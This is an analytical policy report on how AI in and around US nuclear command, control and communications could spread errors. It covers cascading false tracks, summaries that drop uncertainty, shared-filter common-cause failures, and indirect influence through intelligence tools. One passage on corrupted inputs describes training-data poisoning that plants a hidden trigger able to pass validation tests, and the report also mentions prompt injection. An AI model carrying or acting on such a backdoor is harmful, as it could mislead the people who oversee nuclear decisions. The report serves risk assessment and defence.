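# Anticipating how AI could cause cascading and emergent failures in nuclear decision-making

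## The nuclear decision chain and the call for research

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits or withholds orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the country. Many of them date from the Cold War, and the Pentagon's current effort to replace them has prompted proposals to use artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every stage.

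US policy keeps the decision to launch with a person. It is unclear whether AI could still push that person towards unintended nuclear use through errors and interactions that were unforeseen when the software was installed. In October 2024, the general then in charge of US nuclear forces asked for research into that possibility. Understanding his request requires some knowledge of the decision chain, the sequence of events that runs from a sensor to a launched missile. The US decision chain is the best documented.

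### From sensor to launch

Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of rocket motors, radars on the ground track objects in flight, and aircraft fill the gaps. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, software compares the data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. It raises an alert automatically when the data exceed them. The United States also requires two independent kinds of sensor to detect the threat, so a radar has to confirm what a satellite has picked up.

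The alert then goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where people assess whether the attack is real. Automated software merges the raw feeds and characterises the threat, and officers check the result against other sources before passing it up the chain of command. If the attack still appears real, the president holds an emergency conference with senior nuclear advisers, who explain what they believe is happening and set out the possible strikes and their consequences. Software also helps the command centres present these options quickly.

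Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and no one else has to approve it. Authentication then lets the forces verify that the order is genuine. Pre-programmed systems compose the message with its codes, networks transmit it, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft execute it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit body, explains that the order can go out in minutes and that the president cannot cancel it after learning that the alarm was false.

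Warning, decision and launch all have to fit within a missile's flight time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a missile takes about 30 minutes to reach US territory from the other side of the planet and about 15 from a submarine stationed nearer. NTI puts the US launch process at two minutes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and twelve for submarine-launched ones. Subtracting those times from a 30-minute flight leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

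If the president takes ten minutes and the ICBM crews take two, about 18 of the 30 minutes remain for detection, assessment, the conference, the briefing and the transmission of the order. In the 15-minute case, only three remain. These estimates are crude because the figures come from different organizations and because submarines hidden at sea, unlike silos, can wait out an attack. Still, with so little time available, any software that saves a minute or two is appealing.

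The time pressure comes from one policy, launch under attack, which is the option to fire ICBMs after Russian missiles have launched but before they land. Some analysts outside government doubt that the United States should keep this option, because the time pressure could cause an accidental launch. A president could also order nuclear use during a conventional war, with no incoming missiles and days to decide. That decision would depend less on the sensors and more on intelligence reports and military plans.

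### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must give the president the means to authorise nuclear use in a crisis, and it must prevent unauthorised or accidental use. These two requirements, which the Congressional Research Service takes from the Pentagon's handbook, are in tension.

The two-sensor condition reduces false alerts but makes missed attacks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor misses one attack in a hundred and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If an alert needs both sensors, false alerts fall to one day in a million, provided that the sensors err for unrelated reasons. But the pair now misses about two attacks in a hundred, because a miss by either sensor blocks the alert. Waiting for the second confirmation also takes time. Authentication involves a similar tradeoff, because the codes that stop an impostor will also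 stop a real president who cannot produce them.

The conflict between "always" and "never" also applies to AI tools. A program that deletes false missile tracks helps with "never", but it fails at "always" if it deletes a real one. A program that prepares strike options faster helps with "always", but it may shorten the time in which somebody would have noticed a mistake. Any claim that a tool makes the chain safer therefore needs to be supported by two error rates, one for "always" and one for "never", and public descriptions of such tools usually focus on only one.

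### What Cotton asked for

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton headed US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the country's nuclear forces. On 28 October he spoke in Omaha to a conference of defence intelligence and information technology staff. His *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* is mostly an appeal for better data and networks. He wanted information to flow freely between systems, and machine analysis to replace manual entry wherever possible. He said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person decides. He insisted that AI must never make the decisions itself.

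In a single sentence, Cotton called for research on three risks that AI could bring to nuclear decisions: "cascading effects of AI models, emergent and unexpected behaviors, and indirect integration". He did not define the terms, give examples, or name a method, budget or deadline.

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a later policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, loosely paraphrases Cotton's sentence as a call for research to "map" cascading risks, emergent behaviours and "unintended pathways". Both quoted phrases are the memo's, and they change the meaning somewhat. "Map" suggests that somebody could list every route to disaster, which Cotton did not claim. Indirect integration also need not be unintended, since an intelligence agency may deliberately buy an AI tool for its own work and the tool's output may still reach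 a nuclear decision.

Since Cotton left the terms open, working definitions have to come from ordinary engineering usage.

A *cascading failure* is one in which a first error causes further errors, so that the final harm is greater than the first error would have caused alone. For example, a program might mistake a burning gas pipeline for a missile launch. A second program, which merges sensor data, might then interpret an unclear radar echo as a warhead because a launch had been reported. A planning tool could then rank retaliatory strikes for an attack that is not happening.

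*Emergent behaviour* arises from interactions among a system's parts, so nobody can find it by examining each part alone. Suppose a warning program lowers its alarm threshold whenever an intelligence program reports high tension, while the intelligence program counts recent alarms as a sign of tension. Each program meets its specification and would pass a test on its own. Once connected, they can drive alarms and reported tension upward from almost nothing, without the initial error that a cascade needs. Cotton's phrase "emergent and unexpected" may also cover surprising behaviour by a single model.

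*Indirect integration* occurs when AI used outside NC3, for instance in intelligence analysis or conventional planning, influences nuclear decisions. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise a night's intercepted messages. If the summary wrongly states that a rival has moved warheads out of storage, the claim could reach the president in a routine briefing, even if no NC3 system uses AI.

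Most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, as Saltini and colleagues point out, so the border around NC3 is blurred. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. In his speech, Cotton recommended AI partly because it allows more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. The measures he wanted for speed and shared information would therefore also increase the third risk he wanted studied.

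### Three kinds of software that go by the name of AI

People who say AI has been part of NC3 "for decades" and people who say it would be reckless to add it can both be right, because they are talking about different software.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could predict and verify. A rule-based program fails in situations its designers did not anticipate. For example, if a reflection exceeds the heat threshold, the program will raise the alarm, both at the time and on every replay. The false alarm is dangerous, but engineers can reproduce the fault, find the rule that caused it and change it.

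A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories, say "missile" and "not a missile", using a boundary learned from examples. It can pick up patterns too subtle to write down as rules. But it goes wrong on inputs unlike its examples, and an adversary can craft inputs to fool it or corrupt the training data. If the classifier is a deep neural network, with many layers of learned numerical settings, engineers cannot trace its errors to a single faulty rule. No state has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so training examples of the event that matters most have to come from tests and simulations.

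Large language models are also deep networks, trained on huge bodies of text to predict the next fragment of a sequence. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network, considered them the most serious risk of the three because they are opaque, vulnerable to cyber-attack and prone to stating falsehoods confidently. Models have become far more capable since then, but the Federation of American Scientists memo still lists the same weaknesses and adds prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read.

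In practice, a language model's mistake is harder for the next person in the chain to spot than a classifier's. If a classifier mislabels a track, data from a second sensor may contradict the label. But when a language model puts a false, well-written sentence in a briefing, the reader can't distinguish it from the true sentences around it just by reading.

### AI in and near NC3 in late 2026

Rule-based software is already in service. Mishra and Reiner report that missile warning systems use it to identify launches and trajectories before people validate the result. Saltini and colleagues add automated threat assessment, automatic reports on the readiness of nuclear forces, software that displays options, and the systems that compose launch messages. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a November 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi still describes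 US early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

There is less evidence of machine learning in service. The clearest case is Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for air and missile attack. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data was previously held in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner base their account of the program on a 2021 news report. They also write that language-processing tools "could be and often are" applied to communications and intelligence reports, but they do not identify a particular system.

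Other uses are still planned or in development. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, and Agahi still discusses its benefits conditionally. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss.

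TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports what officers at a symposium hoped AI could do. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted it to choose the fastest and safest route for sending an order to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop in case the data were corrupt, but did not explain how that person would know they were. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of predicting maintenance needs. In November 2024, Cotton hoped to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

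The rest is conjecture, some of it reasonable. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action and to re-rank targets continuously as new intelligence arrives, though they acknowledge that secrecy forced them to rely on inference. They also consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear laboratories. This is weak evidence, because the laboratories research weapons and test models for nuclear risks but do not run the command network. In testimony to Congress in March 2025, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, Cotton still spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). No one has publicly confirmed that NC3 contains a large language model, but the lack of confirmation proves little because much of the system is classified.

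Nuclear AI does not seem to be a priority at the Pentagon for now. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who had written on the subject in 2024, judged in June 2026 that it was "clearly taking a back seat" there, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Richard Correll, who has led STRATCOM since December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), included the integration of AI and autonomous systems among current modernisation tasks. Correll was describing the Pentagon's work in general, so his account is compatible with theirs.

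A limited role for AI in nuclear systems is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI can affect nuclear decisions indirectly through other military work. The Pentagon is adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and Scharre and Depp report that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article in The New Republic, argues from contracting records and commanders' statements that similar tools are entering "left of launch" work, predicting an enemy's missile launch and disabling the missile beforehand. If so, AI may help officials judge whether a nuclear-armed state appears to be preparing an attack, well before warning sensors can detect anything.

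Much less is public about other countries. Saltini found that all five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) already had older forms of AI in their NC3, but official sources gave few details about plans for newer ones. Russia inherited the Soviet Dead Hand, now known as Perimeter, which was designed for retaliation after the leadership had been destroyed. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, treats it as an early precedent for automation in nuclear command, but it is a Cold War system and not evidence of modern machine learning.

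China's military writes of "intelligentised" warfare, with AI at every level. Its NC3 is also simpler and has less old hardware, which Saltini and colleagues think lets it deploy new technology quickly. This is an estimate of what China could do and isn't based on any particular Chinese system. France and the United Kingdom have put AI at the centre of their defence strategies but have said little about its nuclear use. The primer describes India's and Pakistan's command bodies as centralised and close to the political leadership, which raises concern about single points of failure whatever software they run.

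## How AI could pass errors down the decision chain

### What a map of failure pathways has to contain

Even the simplest map of the decision chain, a list of its sensors, programs, networks and people, would be long. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association.

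To show how a mistake in one component reaches a president, the map has to go beyond a list and record what information each component passes on and what the recipient does with it. Suppose a satellite mistakenly reports a launch. A radar operator may respond by looking harder at the screen, while a program that merges sensor data may accept a weaker radar echo as confirmation. Both receive the same message over the same link, but only the program's response makes the satellite's error more likely to spread.

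The map also has to show which decisions the information feeds, including those other than launch under attack. *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) lists five that a leader may face as a regional war escalates: whether to send nuclear signals, whether to make limited first use of nuclear weapons, how to respond to an enemy's limited use, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to go to all-out nuclear war. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, who wrote the paper, regard escalation from a conventional war as the most likely route to nuclear use. If they are right, a map that begins at the warning satellites omits most of that route.

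For each step, analysts need to know how long it takes and the latest moment at which a correction would still help. A correction after the missiles have launched is too late, because nobody can recall them.

Shared dependencies are harder to map. Two programs that never exchange data can still fail together if they run the same model, were trained on the same data or get updates from the same supplier. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in power grids, water systems and other civil infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that models that cover only physical connections miss these links. Inventories of the models, datasets and services behind AI products are still immature. The review also found little evidence on how AI failures spread from one system to another, with only 23 of its 226 sources relevant to the question. There is even less public evidence about nuclear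 systems, so most of the pathways below are based on engineering reasoning rather than recorded accidents.

Finally, the map has to mark feedback loops, where an output feeds back in as an input. For example, the warning program lowers its alarm threshold when tension is high, and the intelligence program counts alarms as a sign of tension. If each false alarm raises the tension score enough to cause an average of 0.5 more alarms, then one alarm leads to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or two in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. If it is more than one, the alarms can multiply until somebody intervenes. Engineers would not find this average in either program's specification, because it depends on how they connected the two.

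An AI component needs a fuller entry than an ordinary one. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) proposes judging an AI component by the combination of the model's characteristics, its place inside or beside NC3, and the human control and redundancy around it. For example, an image-recognition model in early warning could be useful if a separate system checks its output, but very dangerous if nothing does.

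### How a wrong detection becomes an accepted fact

The burning gas pipeline shows how an error can gain credibility as it travels. The details here are invented.

A satellite detects a hot plume, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.8 for "missile". The score is above the threshold, so the software creates a track, a database entry with a time, a place and the label "launch". The next program receives an entry that looks the same as one for a real missile. It calculates where the missile should be by now and searches the radar data there. A search for faint echoes in one patch of sky will often find one. The record then shows a launch supported by two sources, although the second would have reported nothing without the first.

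Another program projects the impact point and the minutes remaining. These details make the warning more specific and so make it seem better supported, but they all derive from the fire that the classifier mistook for a launch. The planning tool then ranks retaliatory strikes. Every program after the classifier may have worked as designed, but each calculated what follows from a launch without checking whether one had occurred.

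Saltini notes that vision models can hallucinate objects even without a malfunction, because they work by statistical association. A health check on the classifier's software may therefore find nothing wrong.

A good tracking program should soon drop this track, because a pipeline fire stays in place while a missile climbs. But the correction has to reach everywhere the error reached. If the tracker deletes its own entry but the projected impact point stays on a display in the command centre, the officers there still see signs of a missile. The map therefore has to show the route each program uses to withdraw information it has passed on, and how long that takes.

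When a filter deletes a real missile as clutter, the error is harder to catch than a false track. The later programs receive no data on the missile, so an officer who checks their output has no entry to question.

### How summaries lose uncertainty

In the pipeline case, a score of 0.8 became the word "launch", which removed the uncertainty. Written reports can repeat this loss several times. No one appears to have published a measurement of this in a nuclear command, so the argument for it rests on arithmetic.

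Suppose an image model detects vehicles near a missile base and assigns a 70% probability that they are missile launchers. An analyst then judges that, if they are launchers, there is a 70% chance that they carry live missiles. A regional desk judges that, if they do, there is a 70% chance that the movement is not an exercise. Each judgment could fairly be described as "likely", but the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If a language model condenses the reports into one line, it might write that the rival has dispersed armed launchers and that this is not an exercise, and the reader would take this as settled even though it is probably false.

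Human staff have always shortened reports and dropped qualifications. With language models, this can happen more times before anyone reads the original, because one model can summarise another's summary.

Summaries can also leave out unlikely possibilities. A 5% chance that an attack is being prepared may be the most important item in a night's intelligence, but a tool that reports only the most likely interpretation will omit it. In the previous section's terms, this omission is an "always" failure, unlike the first summary's error, which is a "never" failure.

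Passing along numerical confidence scores with the verbal assessments would only partly prevent these errors. A model's score of 0.7 can be treated as a 70% probability only if someone has checked that the model is right about 70% of the time when it gives that score. The next person in the chain also needs to know whether the estimates came from separate evidence, because reports from three offices are much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same image.

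### Two alarms from one mistake

The assumption that evidence is separate matters most where sensors have to confirm each other. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that the US Defense and State Departments describe launch under attack as relying on warning information from multiple independent sensors. Satellites measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves, so something that fools one would not necessarily fool the other. But if the same AI filter processes both streams before an operator sees them, its mistakes can appear in both.

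This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose the probability of an attack, before any alarm, is 1 in 100,000. Each of two sensors detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001. Both alarms have gone off.

If the sensors err independently, the probabilities of two alarms are:

- during an attack, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
- with no attack, 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

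Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way. It divides the probability of an attack with two alarms by the total probability of two alarms:

(0.00001 × 0.9801) / (0.00001 × 0.9801 + 0.99999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.907

That is about 91%. Now let both streams pass through a shared AI filter, so that when the first sensor gives a false alarm the second gives one too half the time. Detection of real attacks stays the same. With no attack, the probability of two alarms becomes 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and the calculation becomes:

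(0.00001 × 0.9801) / (0.00001 × 0.9801 + 0.99999 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.019

The chance of an attack is now about 2%. This is easier to see as a count over ten billion occasions when the sensors might give an alarm.

| | Independent sensors | Shared AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions with a real attack | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Real attacks that set off both alarms | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Occasions with no attack that set off both alarms | about 10,000 | about 5,000,000 |
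| Chance that two alarms mean an attack | about 91% | about 2% |

The filter has made false double alarms 500 times as common, so they swamp the real ones.

An operator who wrongly assumes the sensors are independent will overestimate the chance of attack after the second alarm. The first alarm raises the chance from 0.001% to about 1%, with or without the shared filter. If the sensors are independent, a second alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one, so it raises the chance from 1% to 91%. With the shared filter, it is only about twice as likely (0.99 against 0.5), so it raises the chance from 1% to 2%. The operator sees the same two alarms in both cases. Careful reasoning does not prevent the mistake, because nothing on the display gives the operator reason to doubt the false assumption about the software.

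Even a much weaker connection would make two alarms far less reliable as evidence of an attack. If the second false alarm followed the first only one time in a hundred, two alarms would correctly indicate an attack about 49% of the time. Testing the sensors one at a time would not necessarily reveal the connection, since each could keep its false-alarm rate of 0.001. Testers would have to run both together on material that fools the filter.

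This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. The filter is only one possible cause. Two filters from different suppliers might make the same error if both learned from the same simulated attacks. An officer's approval may also add less protection than the procedure assumes. If she checks the alarm by reading an AI summary of the filtered data, she is relying on the same evidence that raised it. To check it independently, she would need information that had not passed through the filter, such as the raw radar return or a telephone report from the radar site.

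Thapa and colleagues describe the same exposure in civil infrastructure, where one compromised model, library or update channel can affect every operator that uses it. They also point out that protective software can spread a disturbance. A filter meant to suppress false warnings would be an example if it gave two sensors the same weakness.

### Corrupted inputs

An adversary can cause these errors deliberately. Peacetime error rates are then a poor guide, because the adversary chooses both the input and its timing.

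An attacker can introduce errors by adding altered examples to a model's training data, which teach the model to respond wrongly to a particular signal. For instance, it might learn to label a missile as a decoy whenever the exhaust flickers in a certain pattern. Thapa and colleagues warn that such a model can pass its validation tests if the test data do not contain the signal. It would then work normally until the attacker used the signal. Su and colleagues add that the opacity of AI systems makes skewed outputs more dangerous, since staff cannot easily trace them to their source.

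Attackers can also alter a model's inputs instead of the model itself. Shanahan expects them to fabricate audio or video of leaders during a crisis, and to use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators analysts watch for signs of attack. If a forged speech appears on twenty websites, several intelligence tools may pick it up separately. Their reports would then seem to corroborate each other, even though they all rely on the same forgery.

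Thapa and colleagues describe such an attack on a hypothetical electricity grid. Its staff use an AI assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator with too many alerts and too little time accepts it because it seems to fit the procedures. Neighbouring systems come under strain, and other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. A nuclear decision chain has more people and fewer automatic actions, but officers who try to verify a recommendation may still consult a tool that draws on the same altered source.

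Su and colleagues cite an expert dialogue between China and the United States, which warned that a third party hoping to provoke a conflict might try to make the United States believe that it was under attack. A state planning a first strike would prefer to suppress the warning, since faking one would invite retaliation for an attack it had not launched. The dialogue also raised the danger of cyberattacks on systems that serve both military and civilian users, which could affect nuclear operations even if the attacker did not intend to.

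### Speed and the checks it removes

People can catch many of these errors if they have time to look. AI could give them more time because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, software can sort large volumes of sensor data much faster than people can. Whether this helps them catch errors depends on how the command uses the time saved.

Suppose an assessment takes six minutes, four to sort the data and two to phone a radar site. New software cuts the sorting to one minute. The command can keep the call and finish in three minutes, leaving three for further checks. Or it can decide that assessments should now take one minute. The call is then the slowest step, and someone proposes dropping it.

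Dropping an independent check may let many more false warnings through. If each check catches nine false warnings in ten, one in 1,000 gets past three independent checks, compared with one in 100 for two. Removing a check can therefore outweigh a considerable improvement in the software, particularly if it was the only check that did not rely on AI.

Some of the pressure on decision-makers comes from outside the warning system. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025) warns that AI in conventional forces may shorten decision time in a crisis, and that opaque recommendations from a decision-support tool can bias a leader towards acting. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired a supersonic BrahMos missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country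 had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile reportedly had AI-based guidance, but its speed and the short distance explain the lack of time. Su and colleagues infer from the episode that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response. If it did, nobody would have time to check the AI's output in a similar attack.

Errors may also spread faster than people can contain them. According to Thapa and colleagues, failures can take hours to spread through physical connections but can move through software at the speed of automation. They argue that operators should measure the whole interval from the start of unsafe behaviour to its effective containment, including the time to validate, interpret and escalate the alert and decide what to do. A monitor that detects a fault in a second offers little protection if staff need five minutes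 to work out which displays the fault has affected.

Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, expect the problem to grow when AI is combined with other new technologies, such as cyber operations, deepfakes and anti-satellite weapons. They argue that these combinations can shorten warning times, overwhelm decision-makers and create unpredictable feedback. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, illustrates the danger with two fictional wars over Taiwan, in which AI on both sides makes events move faster than officers can follow. Because these scenarios are fictional, they show that such a sequence is conceivable but not how likely it is.

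Time pressure does not affect every nuclear decision equally. Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time, and to deliberate a little even under a short-notice attack. If a conventional war has been going on for a week, a president can ask for the evidence behind a claim, but by then nobody may remember where the claim came from.

### AI outside the nuclear system

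By the time a president considers nuclear use in such a war, days of briefings have shaped the picture of what the enemy is doing. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, argues that AI can influence that picture even if there is no AI in NC3. His first example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 and which uses computer vision models. His second is the use of language models for problem scoping and mission analysis, the early staff work that defines a military task and sets out what the planners know about it.

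In a hypothetical case, a vision model examines images of a rival's base and counts a dozen fuel trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst enters the count in a database. A staff officer at a conventional command asks a language model to draft a mission analysis, and the draft includes the false claim that the rival has begun to disperse its missiles. The commander moves aircraft as a precaution. Intelligence staff report both the supposed dispersal and the commander's reaction to Washington, where nuclear advisers use them as background. None of these people has used AI for a nuclear purpose, and a safety review confined to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would not have covered either model.

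The two-sensor calculation illustrates this effect. It began with a 1 in 100,000 probability of attack, which officers estimate largely from intelligence. Suppose the false report of dispersal leads them to raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. Two alarms would then seem to imply a 66% chance of attack, when the correct figure is still 2%. The sensors and their shared filter have not changed, but the error in the intelligence tool has made a false warning persuasive.

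Shanahan worries most that leaders may not know when AI has influenced their view through such routes. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This seems sensible, but every later summary would have to keep the disclosure, and a short briefing has little room for notes on method. He also points out that AI output written for other purposes can reach nuclear planning without attribution. He presents an argument rather than measurements, and he does not show that output from Maven or a language model has ever influenced a nuclear decision.

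Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, similarly concludes that a malfunction or data manipulation in an intelligence platform or a conventional system could spread to NC3 and influence a nuclear decision. She mentions arms control verification as another possible route, since faulty data might make a state appear to have violated an agreement.

Conventional weapons can also affect the nuclear system by damaging or threatening it, which a map of information flows alone would not show. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones hit Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. A drone's guidance software sends no data to Russian NC3, but it can help disable a radar, and officers must then judge a possible attack with less information. Chernavskikh and Palayer also worry that autonomy in weapons that can strike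 nuclear forces may make a state doubt that it could still retaliate.

### Where the nuclear system ends

Experts disagree about whether AI is entering nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought indirect integration "all but certain". Sethi describes machine learning and AI as "increasingly integrated into nuclear command systems" in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*. Part of the disagreement is over whether "AI" includes the rule-based software long used in missile warning. The rest is over what belongs to nuclear command. NORAD's Pathfinder, for example, serves an organisation that watches for both aircraft and missiles, so one analyst could count it as nuclear and another as air defence.

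Official definitions of NC3 differ. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the US definition includes infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction and management of forces. If both governments promised to keep machine learning out of NC3, their promises could cover different systems.

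Under American doctrine, whether an AI system counts as part of the nuclear system depends on the definition used. Doctrine distinguishes NC3, the means of communication and control, from nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Shanahan lists the five functions of NC2, including situation monitoring, which covers collecting and assessing information on "worldwide events of interest". By that description, a language model that summarises foreign news for an intelligence agency performs part of a nuclear function, though it would not appear on an inventory of NC3 equipment.

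The choice affects what the US promise of human control means. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. Su and colleagues observe that states have not fully spelled out which actions these are. If "informing" covers only the emergency conference, the pledge does not apply to the image model or the mission analysis, but if it covers whatever changed the president's mind, the pledge applies to a large part of the intelligence system.

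There is a good case for mapping only nuclear systems. STRATCOM can inspect and change those systems, but no single office controls every tool that might influence a president. A map of every influence would also have no obvious end, since it would have to include even the newspapers a president reads. Durkalec and colleagues doubt that technology alone will determine a nuclear decision, because leaders also weigh politics, strategy, law and morality, and may act from fear or humiliation. The same combination of technologies may encourage restraint in one situation and escalation in another. An arrow on the map from a language model to a launch order could therefore greatly overstate the model's influence.

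Shanahan wants the assessment to cover conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and information networks, though he admits that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. To keep the work manageable, he proposes ranking influences from the most likely to the most dangerous. This is more practical than a complete map, but it requires estimating how likely pathways are when nobody has yet observed them.

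As a compromise, analysts could include a system in the map if a plausible error in it could change a nuclear decision before somebody with separate evidence caught the error. This rule would exclude most newspapers and include the model that mistook fuel trucks for launchers. But analysts can apply it only after tracing where the system's output goes, which is what the map is meant to show. They would have to draw a provisional boundary, trace the information that crosses it, and move the boundary when they find a route they had missed.

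Some AI errors will travel by routes that are not in the records. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or documentation, such as a public chatbot that an engineer consults during a fault. If an intelligence analyst used a chatbot on a long report at the end of a shift, no procurement file or network diagram would show it, so investigators would have to ask the analyst.

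## The case for adopting AI under human judgement

Many people who accept that AI can pass errors down the decision chain still want more AI in it. They argue that the chain already suffers from errors, delays and overlooked data, and that software could reduce these while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. STRATCOM takes this view. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, made a detailed civilian case for it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks in January 2024.

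Published opinion seems to lean against using AI in nuclear operations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a cost-benefit analysis, used the chatbot Perplexity to find several hundred works published since 2022, most of them apparently negative. But that assessment left out writing by the US military, the source of much of the support.

### What AI could add

Early-warning staff have more data than they can read. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads STRATCOM, told a 2026 intelligence conference that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Such signs could reveal a false warning as well as a real attack.

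In the earlier example, two independent alarms put the chance of an attack at 91%. A state planning a first strike would probably also move submarines, disperse bombers and change its radio traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software detects such preparations before 90% of real attacks and falsely reports them 10% of the time when no attack is coming. If it detects nothing, that result is nine times as likely without an attack as with one (0.9 against 0.1), so the odds of an attack fall from 9.8:1 to about 1.1:1, a chance of about 52%.

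A president told that an attack is 52% likely to be real has much more reason to wait than one told 91%. People could not search all that data by hand in the few minutes available. The benefit disappears if the software relies on the same evidence as the alarms. Using the software also weakens the "always" side, because it would find nothing before one in ten real attacks.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that it could do so by analysing warning data faster and more thoroughly. The gain would be greatest if the software noticed preparations days before a launch. With a day's notice that a rival was fuelling missiles, a president could telephone the rival's leader, whereas ten minutes would barely be enough for a briefing. But Messmer warns that a model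 trained on other crises, for lack of data from nuclear ones, may miss or misread the signals.

The case for better communications depends less on rare data, because software can watch a network for intruders every day and engineers can test it against staged attacks. Scharre and Depp noted this kind of progress in the cybersecurity of NC3. A president faces less pressure to launch before incoming missiles land when confident that submarines will survive an attack and that orders will still reach them. AI could therefore reduce the danger of a false warning without changing the warning system. Depp and Scharre similarly list more resilient retaliatory forces among AI's main benefits.

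### The risks of refusing

For STRATCOM, the main risk of refusing AI is falling behind. Correll said that the first nation to harness it fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also complained that individual agencies keep intelligence data to themselves. Cotton, his predecessor, had warned in 2024 that without common, trusted data senior leaders might lack information they need or receive contradictory reports. On this view, the president's information would still be filtered under a ban on AI, since overloaded staff would decide what to pass on and what to leave unread.

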